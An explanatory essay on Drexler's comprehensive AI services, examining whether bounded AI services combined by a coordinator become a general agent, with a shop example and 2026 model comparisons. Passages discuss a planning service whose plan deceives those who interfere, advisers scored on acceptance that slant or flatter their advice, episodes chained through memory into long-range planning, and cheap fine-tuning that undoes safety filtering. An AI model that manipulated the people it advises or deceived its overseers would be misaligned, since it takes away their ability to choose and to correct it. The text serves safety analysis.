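# Whether collections of narrow AI services stay narrow or become general agents

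## What narrow services, general systems and agents are

Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often picture a unitary agent, meaning one system with one set of goals that plans and acts as a whole. Some proposals for making AI safer instead picture many specialised AI services. Each does a bounded job, such as translating a document or forecasting sales, and people get broad ability by using the services together. Such a collection might remain a set of limited tools, or it might turn into the general agent it was meant to replace. Which happens depends on the parts and on whatever joins them, and people use the words for both loosely.

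### Four terms

A *narrow service* is an AI system that people build and use for one bounded kind of task. The standard example is machine translation, which takes text in one language and produces text in another. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. A system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge, and a translator could know more than any human being even if all it did was translate. Knowing a lot of chemistry helps a system translate chemistry books, and the long report that followed the talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), adds psychology, history and geophysics to the useful subjects.

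*General capability* is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, an indefinitely wide range of tasks. A present-day chatbot is a familiar example, since the same model can draft a letter, repair a computer program and explain a tax form. Official definitions are a little looser. Australia's Department of Industry, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding and translating. A machine with forty fixed functions can also do many different tasks, but it cannot learn another. This is why learning matters, and the ability to learn doesn't always go with the ability to perform. Drexler notes that we call children intelligent because they can learn, and senior experts intelligent because they can already solve hard problems.

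*Agency*, in the sense that matters for a collection of services, means choosing actions to bring about a goal and adjusting them when circumstances change. A self-driving car does this when it meets a closed road and finds another way to the same address. Researchers don't agree on where agency begins. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out seven widely differing definitions from computer science. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A stricter one, from 2023, requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A thermostat fails the last condition because its maker specified all its behaviour.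 Russell and Norvig treated autonomy as a matter of degree, writing in a passage that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) discusses that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning.

A *coordination layer* is whatever decides which service does what, passes results between services and combines them. On a building site, the main contractor does this by booking the electrician before the plasterer, passing measurements along and making sure everyone's work fits together. For AI services, the layer could be a person, a fixed script or another service. Drexler observed that complex services often combine specialised ones, some of which coordinate the others. The layer can also be spread across the system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on risks from groups of AI agents, cites a proposal to coordinate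 agents through markets, using prices instead of a manager. When a single component coordinates the others, it is called an *orchestrator*, and it is usually a general language model that assigns them work.

### Three questions that need separate answers

For any collection of services, one can ask whether each part is narrow, whether the whole is general in capability, and whether the whole is an agent.

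People often treat general systems and agents as the same thing. Drexler avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because, he said, people who use it mean an AGI *agent*, and calling a system "general" then implies a claim about its goals that nobody has argued for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agency in terms of four properties, which are generality, autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity. But they grade each property on its own scale, so a system can be high on one and low on another.

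| System | Is each part narrow? | Is the whole general? | Is the whole an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation website | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Barely |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cloud platform renting out specialised AI services | Yes | Yes, in its customers' hands | No |
| Chatbot answering a single question | No | Yes | Barely, if at all |
| Company staffed by people | No | Yes | Usually |

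The thermostat and the cloud platform are the clearest opposites. A thermostat has a goal, say 20 degrees, and it switches the heating on or off as the room cools or warms. It can do nothing else. A cloud platform may offer speech recognition, image recognition, translation, search and a few hundred other services, which between them cover an enormous range of work, yet the platform is not steering towards any outcome. Each service waits for a customer to call it. (The company that owns the platform certainly has goals, but the company is a different system.)

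In the cloud case, the platform leaves it to the customer to combine the services for a new job. The whole is therefore general only if it includes the customer, and much of the argument about AI services is about what happens when software takes over the customer's role. The table also simplifies real platforms, which now rent out general language models alongside the specialised services, so their parts are no longer all narrow.

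Safety researchers worry about general systems made from parts that are not general. *Distributional AGI Safety* uses the name *patchwork AGI* for general capability that first appears in a group of AI agents with complementary skills, none of them general alone. The paper draws on two human precedents, corporations and financial markets. A corporation can act as an agent in its own right. A financial market combines its participants' information into something more capable than any of them but has no goal, even though its members could be similar to a corporation's.

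The essay Keep The Future Human recommends building the same arrangement on purpose, as a composite system that is highly general only as a whole, has no component close to AGI, and stays under strict human control. The first work treats this design as a hazard, while the second treats it as a safeguard. They disagree mainly about what holds the parts together.

### A shop with six services

A hypothetical mail-order kitchenware shop in England uses six AI services to translate messages, forecast demand, set prices, order stock from suppliers, schedule deliveries and draft replies to customers. No software connects the services, so the owner joins them by copying a result from one window and typing it into the next.

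A customer in Lyon writes to the shop in French to complain about a late parcel, and mentions that the dockers at Le Havre will strike from Monday. The shop's cast-iron pans come from a French foundry in containers that pass through Le Havre. The warehouse has 240 pans and the shop sells 60 a week. The next container is due in three weeks, when 60 pans should be left, so the present price is fine if the container arrives on time. What has to happen for the news of the strike to change that price?

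1. The translation service turns the email into English. It does this equally well whether or not the remark about the dockers matters to anyone.
2. Someone notices that an aside in a complaint about a parcel might bear on the shop's stock. The customer-reply service has no reason to pick this out, as its task is to answer the complaint.
3. Someone connects the aside to a fact that is nowhere in the email, namely the route the pans take. That fact sits in the purchasing records.
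4. Someone judges whether the customer is likely to be right and how long the delay might last. Suppose the guess is three weeks.
5. Someone asks the forecasting service about the next six weeks instead of the next three. The forecast is 360 pans, which is 120 more than the shop has.
6. The pricing service receives the new arrival date and finds a price at which about 40 pans a week will sell, so that the stock lasts.

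The narrow services translate, forecast and price. The owner does everything else on the list, such as reading an email and remembering something, and she may not think of it as work.

A programmer could automate this path with a rule that searches translated emails for the word "strike" near the name of a port, looks up which goods pass through that port and pushes back their arrival dates. The rule would work on Monday's email, but it would do nothing with an email about a fire at the foundry or a television chef who has just praised cast iron. The owner could write more rules, and they might be enough for a small shop with steady trade.

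She could also hand her role to a general language model, which would probably catch the chef and the fire. But the collection would then contain a general component, and if she told the model to keep the shop profitable and let it place orders and change prices, the shop's software would be choosing actions to achieve a goal. The six services would be unchanged, so an inspector who looked only at them could not tell whether the owner or the model was running the shop.

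### Where the safety idea came from

The idea of keeping a person between an AI's calculation and any action is older than AI services. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was assessing the institute, a research charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent maximising some fixed goal. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person to use. Since neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to get anything done in the world, he saw no reason to expect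 it to mislead its user, and he thought that even a very general AI would be far safer in this form. Some had objected that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He replied that this called for security measures against reckless builders more than for a theory of friendly goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which reclassified the proposal as a planning "oracle" that does not modify itself. Another response, *Tools versus agents*, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everybody. A person who sees both plans clearly will choose well, so the tool's safety depends on the quality of its summaries, and a summary of a complicated plan has to leave most of the plan out.

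Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four "castes". According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. The fourth caste is tools, by which Bostrom meant systems that nobody designed to pursue goals. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle. A more capable oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer, and users may not be able to tell which from its answers alone. Bostrom doubted that leaving out the goal would be enough, because a sufficiently powerful search for solutions can turn up plans that its users never intended. The reading-group guide also separates how goal-directed a system is from how much control people keep over what it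 does. Its example is software that reads scientific papers and writes popular books all day, unsupervised and without pursuing any particular outcome. These arguments all concern a single system that may well be general, whereas Drexler's model attributes general capability to an extensible collection of services.

### Why a theory of the mind bears on this

Philosophers of psychology had argued over a very similar question since the 1980s. In 1983 Jerry Fodor asked whether specialised mental parts, which he called modules, could produce general thought. He concluded that they could account for perception and language but not for forming beliefs and making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that a module in his sense works only from its inputs and its own store of information, while any piece of knowledge may bear on any belief.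 "Our botany constrains our astronomy," as Fodor wrote, and in the shop a remark about dockers constrains the price of a pan. His opponents, the massive-modularity theorists, think that the mind consists wholly or largely of modules, though they define the word less strictly. Engineers can connect AI services in ways that evolution never produced in brains, so findings about people can't settle the matter alone. But the dispute does provide a test for any collection of specialised parts, which is to find the step at which information from anywhere might matter and ask what carries it out.

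### The order of judgement

The first question is whether the individual services are narrow. If the shop's "translation service" is really a general language model with a narrow label, the collection already contains general capability. If the services are narrow, the next question is whether coordinating them requires general reasoning or could be left to fixed routines, prices or a person. If it requires a general reasoner, the question is then whether one would arise without anybody planning it, perhaps because the owner gets tired of copying and pasting. Whether the whole system is an agent has to be decided after that, because it depends on what the coordinator does and whose goals it serves. Where to place limits, whether on the services, the connections between them or the coordinator, depends on all of these answers.

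## Stating the proposal: Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest account of how bounded services could add up to general ability. He called the model *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). He thought that people had come to picture advanced AI as a single agent through poor reasoning. In his 2018 talk, he said that early theorists didn't know what AI systems would look like, so they abstracted from the intelligent systems they did know, human beings. He preferred to start from how engineers build AI systems now and ask where that leads.

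Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the clearest definition of a service in his summary of the report. A service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation website fits this definition, and so does a program that plays one game of Go to the end, even though it picks its moves in order to win and changes its plan when its opponent surprises it. CAIS therefore allows agents, provided that each has a limited job that ends.

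### Automating research one task at a time

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers imagined a single system that keeps rewriting itself. Drexler accepts that AI could improve AI very fast, but he argues that this requires no such system:

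1. AI research and development consists of separate tasks, such as devising a training method, writing a test, searching for a better network design and laying out a chip. The tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none of them calls for competence at everything.
2. As AI advances, it becomes able to take over human tasks one by one. The research tasks that people still do are human tasks, so AI can take these over too.
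3. Each task that AI takes over speeds up research, and the research yields better tools for taking over the next.
4. AI can therefore improve AI at a growing pace although no system in the process modifies itself. The improvement happens across a whole field, as it does among human researchers.
5. The same tools can build AI products for customers, so one of the available services is making new services.

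In the second step, Drexler assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any task a person can. He doesn't prove this, but anyone who worries about superintelligence already accepts it.

When Drexler wrote, programs could already tune the settings of a training run and search for better network designs, although people still had to define what each program searched through. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an older example. For each family of models, people once worked out by hand the gradients, which show how to adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Then the software library Theano, and others after it, automated the calculus. This let many more people train networks and, together with large datasets and graphics processors, set off the boom in deep learning. Theano removed one laborious task without improving itself, and people did the rest.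 Drexler thinks similar advances are now happening at once across the tools of machine learning.

In the usual story of an AI takeover, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at seizing control. Drexler argues that developers would first use such a system for ordinary AI development. They would have little reason to isolate it and let it improve itself, he reasons, because separate parts are easier to test, repair and reuse.

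Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop wants software that reads suppliers' contracts and flags penalty clauses. In Drexler's scheme, she gets a contract reader that cannot build anything itself, and separate services develop it. One interprets her request and asks what she counts as a penalty. Others propose a design, train the reader, test it on old contracts and later use her complaints to prepare an upgrade.

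### A translator with wide knowledge and a small job

Translation is Drexler's favourite example of a narrow task that uses wide knowledge. The task is bounded because it starts when text arrives and ends when the translation is delivered. Training rewards good translations and penalises wasted computing, which discourages the system from spending effort on anything else. Drexler argues that harder optimisation makes an AI less likely to break out of a bounded task, though people often assume the opposite. Well-optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Shah makes a comparison with engineers, who optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers without either becoming a generally capable vehicle.

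Google's translation research supplied some evidence that a network's knowledge can broaden while its task stays the same. Google's engineers trained one network on twelve language pairs, using no more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) than a network for a single pair, and it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Such networks represented sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever the language, which suggests that they had learned something about meaning. The examples, the scoring and the limits on computing defined the task well enough without a formal definition of translation.

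Drexler calls the range of tasks that resemble translation an open question. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for jobs from driving a car to engineering a city's transport, but warns that the same understanding could create enormous risks if an autonomous corporation used it to maximise profit without constraint. Translation is a more favourable case than keeping a shop profitable, because a reader can judge a translation without waiting to see what happens in the world, and the translator doesn't need to plan for what comes next.

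### Why build a general agent at all?

In Section 12 of the report, Drexler claims that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value. He is answering two reasons for thinking that such agents are inevitable. One is that self-improving AI will become an agent by itself, which he addresses with the argument about automated research. The other is that agents would be too useful to resist. He replies that people value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every competence. Meeting new demands requires a way to develop new services, which CAIS already includes. A general agent would need the same functions internally, and "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". With separate services, developers can also have independent systems criticise each other's designs.

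Drexler still thought that somebody would build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He expected advanced services to make such agents easier to build, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that the services would arrive first and that people could use them to prepare defences.

Shah doubted the claim about value. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had repeatedly found that one system trained on a whole job, from raw input to final output, outperforms a system built from hand-designed parts. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing, but he thought a single general agent would then outperform them at most tasks. In a comment on the summary, Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time to prepare, asking why someone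 wouldn't build an agent out of services, or use services to design one, as soon as they could. As far as he could tell, Drexler's answer was that agents needed conceptual breakthroughs and services did not, so the defensive plan depended on a guess about the order of discoveries.

### The collection is supposed to become general

Drexler presents comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as a form of general AI, though the proposal is easily mistaken for a plan to keep AI narrow. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In section 39.11 of his report, he states that integrated, extensible AI services are general artificial intelligence. He says they differ from the familiar picture of AGI mainly in being described more concretely and in dropping the assumption that a well-integrated general intelligence must be a unitary agent.

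A large collection of services becomes general when it includes services that develop new ones. When somebody brings the collection a new task, these development services train a new system or combine existing ones. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, and proposes a mechanism for matching each task to the nearest tile. Where there is a gap between tiles, broader and slower services can make a new tile. The first person to ask for something unusual has to wait and pay for the training, as the shop owner did with her contract reader.

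In Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, each service stays bounded, but together they are meant to be general. Drexler denies only that the whole must be an agent, and he argues separately that a system made of rational parts need not maximise anything as a whole. He already accepts that the services could together do anything, so pointing this out is not an objection to his model. A government that wanted to limit what AI can do could therefore not rely on CAIS.

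### What the safety claim assumes

A general collection of services might still be much safer than a general agent, but only if tasks are bounded, episodes are short, development stays separate from use, people choose the goals, and coordination is itself a bounded service. Drexler spread these conditions across the report.

A short task can still have unlimited consequences. Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service how to cure cancer. The service might compute for an hour, print a plan and stop, which satisfies Shah's definition. But the plan could involve deceiving anyone who might interfere, and it could end in human extinction. Dai was imagining a reckless builder who passes plans to other machines without anyone reading them. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan instead of the service, and that this seemed easier to deal with, though he admitted he couldn't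 really say why. Drexler would avoid giving any system such a large task. He divides medical research into jobs such as running experiments, modelling biological systems and comparing proposals, with physicians and regulators overseeing the parts that affect patients. Research institutes already work this way, but someone has to divide up the work.

Short episodes matter because a system that stops after each job gains nothing from plans whose benefits come later. Drexler points out that a trained system can act without learning, so each released version is a fixed piece of software. Shah thought this missed the real worry, which is that systems may learn or plan while in use. A system with access to an external memory might carry out planning that its training did not shape. If the shop's pricing service saves notes on Monday and reads them on Tuesday, the two short episodes start to function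 as a single long episode.

Drexler separates development from use so that research can move fast without its products being released unchecked. He distinguishes basic research, which produces things like better training methods, from applications that act in the world. People can set the aims of basic research and monitor it from outside, without slowing it down by approving every step. Applications get closer attention, and developers test each new version before releasing it. With self-driving cars, for example, a central team can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and then send every car the same upgrade. But if a service in use can commission new services on its own authority, development and use are no longer separate in practice.

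Drexler expects competition to push people into handing quick decisions to AI systems, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but he sees much less pressure to hand over strategy. Officials planned and revised American nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for very swift retaliation. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader loses little by keeping the final choice.

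That choice is less valuable if the adviser slants the options, which was already the problem with Karnofsky's tools. Drexler has a partial answer. Let *V* be the value of a plan if the client follows it, and *p* the probability that she does. Suppose rejected advice has no value. An adviser trained to produce results is scored on *p* × *V*, so it can raise its score by being persuasive. If its developers score it on *V* alone, being persuasive doesn't raise its score.

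Suppose the shop's adviser can offer a plainly described plan worth £1,000, which the owner accepts half the time, or a flattering account of a plan worth £800, which she accepts nine times in ten. An adviser scored on results does better with the flattering account, which yields £720 on average against £500, while an adviser scored on a plan's value if followed does better with the plain one, by £1,000 to £800. Scoring plans on their value if followed removes a reason to manipulate, but developers don't have to use this method, and Drexler expects that competition for customers will often reward the more seductive adviser.

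Coordination is the least well supported of the five. Drexler treats it as one more service, and observes that managing a chemical business takes only a limited part of what its chemists, engineers and accountants know. That is reasonable where the jobs and the links between them are familiar. It is less convincing for the shop, where the owner had to see that a remark about dockers affected the price of a pan. Drexler says that a finished CAIS would include a service that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface, and would behave much like the obedient general agent people imagine. He warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and recommends further study of how to avoid this.

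### A forecast and a recommendation

The report both describes where AI is going and recommends where it should go. Drexler says that developers already produce AI through increasingly automated research and sell it as services, and that they can continue this way to superintelligence. He also recommends that they do so deliberately, because this approach is good for safety. He considers it fortunate that the safer approach is also the current one, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction development is already taking.

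One of the two claims can hold without the other. If the most profitable systems turn out to be general agents, the forecast is wrong, and following the recommendation would mean giving up those systems. Even if the forecast is right, that doesn't make the recommendation sound, because AI could reach people as many services that meet none of the five conditions.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a collection of improving, interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has observed this closely. His praise for the forecast doesn't settle whether the services are bounded.

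### What Drexler revised

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the report came out. By 2023 Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted AI quite well, although the technology had developed in a way he had not anticipated. In 2019 he had argued that general agents would be harder to build than services, because developers would have to fit every function into one system. Language models fit many functions into one system, and he said this weakened the argument significantly, though not decisively. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. This weakens his answer to Wei Dai, since the time for preparation depended on agents being hard to build.

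Drexler also changed his picture of coordination. The 2019 report described a fairly flat arrangement that routes tasks to suitable services. In 2023 he expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and direct other models, becoming the functional equivalent of general agents that serve their users. He still thought people would find this arrangement easier to monitor and correct than a unitary agent, because they could examine and replace its parts. But a component that can interpret any request and direct any model is hard to call narrow. In this version, only time limits, permissions and human approval could keep coordination bounded.

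Drexler's view of the nature of AI has changed much less. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) starts from the fact that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped deep intuitions about what intelligence is. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler for more than a decade, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of his thinking. This is a good objection to the assumption that any intelligent system will want to survive. Language models complicate the objection because they learn from human writing and can imitate human characters, including ones with dangerous aims. Drexler conceded in 2023 that such models could readily act out the worst cases people feared from agents. Clark describes Drexler's recent work as turning towards the institutions people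 need to direct a whole ecology of AI systems.

The 2023 revisions also affect the individual services. Drexler had imagined that each specialised service would contain a specialised system, so a translation service would contain a system built for translation. He now saw one general technology translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions, with developers adapting it to each job through further training and written instructions. This change did not trouble Drexler, because he thought general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill. However, buyers can no longer infer from a service's name what the system inside it can do. A few weeks before Drexler's revisions, Matthew Barnett had published his own proposal for updating the CAIS model, which appears in LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* listing.

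## Checking that each service is narrow

The owner of the kitchenware shop knows that her translation service translates, but she probably doesn't know which model it uses. Two products that look identical on her screen could behave very differently if somebody used them in another way.

### Four ways to be narrow

A service can be narrow in its training, its abilities, its assigned job or its connections. Each calls for a separate check.

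A service has narrow training if its developers used only material for its task. ESM-2, a family of models for analysing proteins, is a clear case because its developers trained it only on protein sequences. An inspector asks the supplier for the training records of the service and of any model the supplier started from. The starting model is easy to overlook, because a supplier can truthfully report that it trained its translator on ten million pairs of sentences even if it began with a model already trained on much of the internet.

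**Abilities.** A service has narrow abilities if it can do little outside its task, regardless of how it was trained. Testers can check this by giving it other tasks. If it does them well, its abilities aren't narrow. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused or the tester may have worded the request badly. Researchers therefore also use *fine-tuning*, a short course of further training on a chosen subject. They measure how much of it the model needs to do the new task well, which gives a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. If a translator can write computer programs after a few minutes of extra training, it already had most of the ability.

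Suppliers usually assign a service its job through written instructions that the model receives before each user's message. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether models keep to such instructions. It gives each model a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation and a stock reply for anything out of scope. It then measures how often the model accepts requests that belong to its job and how often it refuses those that do not, including requests adapted to get past the rules. Both measurements are necessary because a service that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing.

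**Connections.** A translation service has narrow connections if it receives text, returns text and can reach nothing else. An engineer can check this by reading the service's permissions, which should show whether it can search the web, use someone's email account, call other services or keep notes from one job to the next. This is the easiest of the checks, but the result goes out of date when somebody changes the permissions.

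Many translation products now run on a *foundation model*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Such a product may have a narrow job and narrow connections while its training and abilities are as broad as a chatbot's. A supplier can change the product's job and connections by editing a text file, but changing what the model has learned and can do takes more training. The shop's owner could even widen the connections by accident, by ticking a box that lets the translator read her purchasing records.

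Drexler's ideal translator also had wide knowledge, but it had learned to use that knowledge only for translating. A foundation model can use what it knows for almost anything, so any limits that keep it narrow must come from the instructions and permissions around it.

### Why developers start from general models

Matthew Barnett explains why suppliers would build products this way in his proposed update to the CAIS model. He thought Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. That was plausible in 2018, when training took little computing, but it becomes extremely wasteful once a good model takes a huge amount.

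Barnett illustrates this with hypothetical figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving a car. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others later, as the economy grew. If instead a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to any particular task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion to automate, but every later one costs a thousandth of that.

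| Tasks automated | A separate system for each | One general model, adapted to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Let *c* be the cost of automating one task from scratch, *G* the cost of the general model and *a* the cost of adapting it to one task. For *n* tasks, separate systems cost *nc* and the general model costs *G* + *na*. The general model is cheaper once *n* exceeds *G*/(*c* − *a*), which is 1 on Barnett's figures. If the general model cost ten times as much, it would break even at ten tasks, still far fewer than the number of tasks in an economy. The argument depends much more on *a* being small, because if tasks had so little in common that adapting the model cost as much as starting from scratch, the general model would never pay for itself.

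Tasks may have a lot in common. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed CAIS with Drexler over several months, points out in *Comments on CAIS* that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining them in one system is probably more efficient. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, since nobody would have to retrain it, but Ngo thinks it would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. In the shop, translating a complaint and drafting a reply both require understanding what the customer wants, so one model could easily do both. Forecasting next month's sales of pans from last year's has much less in common with either.

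If Barnett is right, many tasks would become cheap to automate at about the same time. Only a few companies could afford to build the general models, which might make the industry easier to control. Services with different names would be built on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could turn up in every service built on it. This weakens Drexler's safeguard of having independent systems criticise each other's work, because two services built on the same model may miss the same mistake.

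Small specialised models still have an advantage because they cost less to run. Barnett expects developers to adapt a general model to a task and then compress it as far as they can without harming its performance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model is used. If a general model costs 1p for each message it translates, a small translator costs 0.1p, and making the small translator costs £9,000, the small one pays for itself after a million messages. The shop, with 50 messages a day, would take about 55 years to reach that number, while a popular translation website might take less than a day. High-volume services are therefore the most likely to become narrow in ability, and a small business will probably keep renting a general model for everything.

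Barnett also notes that some jobs, such as a chief executive's, benefit so much from generality that shrinking the model would lose more than it saved. The closest equivalent in the shop is the owner's job of coordinating the services. By this reasoning, developers have the least reason to narrow the component that coordinates the others.

People may still want narrow products. A company can save money by building on a general model while selling a translator that only translates. The argument is about training and abilities, and doesn't settle how narrow the services' jobs and connections will be.

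### How general and specialised models compare in 2026

Until recently, protein design was a field for specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. OpenAI tested them on 14 kinds of protein task. The table compares some of the results with those of specialised models, using figures from a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), and a Chinese one, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

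| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% (unreleased research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing small proteins that bind to a target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised models helping) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |

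The general models did better on the three computer tests, although GPT-6.2 came slightly below RFdiffusion on the first. The laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so they can be compared only roughly. OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

In the laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins that might bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs that OpenAI's partner Onava made, 35 bound to their targets, and 18 of those were for a single target. The narrow services were still part of the work, but they had become helpers to a general model. An inspector who examined only those services would have missed the model that designed the proteins' shapes.

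A model made for one field may also have only a small lead over general ones. In April 2026 OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. It scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, compared with 0.732 for the general model GPT-5.4. That lead might matter to a drug company, but a business that also needs a model to write letters may not think the difference is worth a second subscription.

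Developers now train models for many fields at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and change. Moonshot reports on its technical blog that it trained the model jointly across hundreds of domains and that the model improved in all of them. If training for one job had made the model worse at others, Moonshot would have had a reason to build separate models, but it evidently found more reason to build a single one.

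AI research matters especially because Drexler's model relies on separate services to automate it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that its general model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

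Drexler expected specialised systems to take over this work, but at Anthropic one general model is doing a growing share of it. Each copy of Claude might still have a limited assignment, such as running one experiment. Each service would then have a narrow job, but the model doing it would still have general abilities.

### Taking abilities out of a general model

If developers keep starting from general models, they could still try to remove the abilities that a service doesn't need. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse once anyone could download it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

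The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had failed 66.7%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. One likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing it, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, so it started with what K3 had already learned.

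Filtering works better when developers do it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without text related to biological weapons. A program set aside every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents. In a milder version, a second program read the set-aside documents during the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology but matched unfiltered models on everything else.

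The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Most earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation for the fragility of the earlier methods: fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, so a little more training can revive them. Further training has much less to revive in a filtered model.

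In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that the ten thousand steps needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker had suitable data. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter was therefore selective, and it had more effect in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

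This is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a determined attacker. Keeping a collection of services narrow is a slightly different problem, because a translator doesn't normally retrain itself, and there may be nobody trying to make it do anything else. Filtering could be enough if only people can retrain the services, but it is much less reassuring in Drexler's full model, where some services develop others. One of those might give the translator extra knowledge to make it more useful, and a cost of $80 would be unlikely to prevent that.

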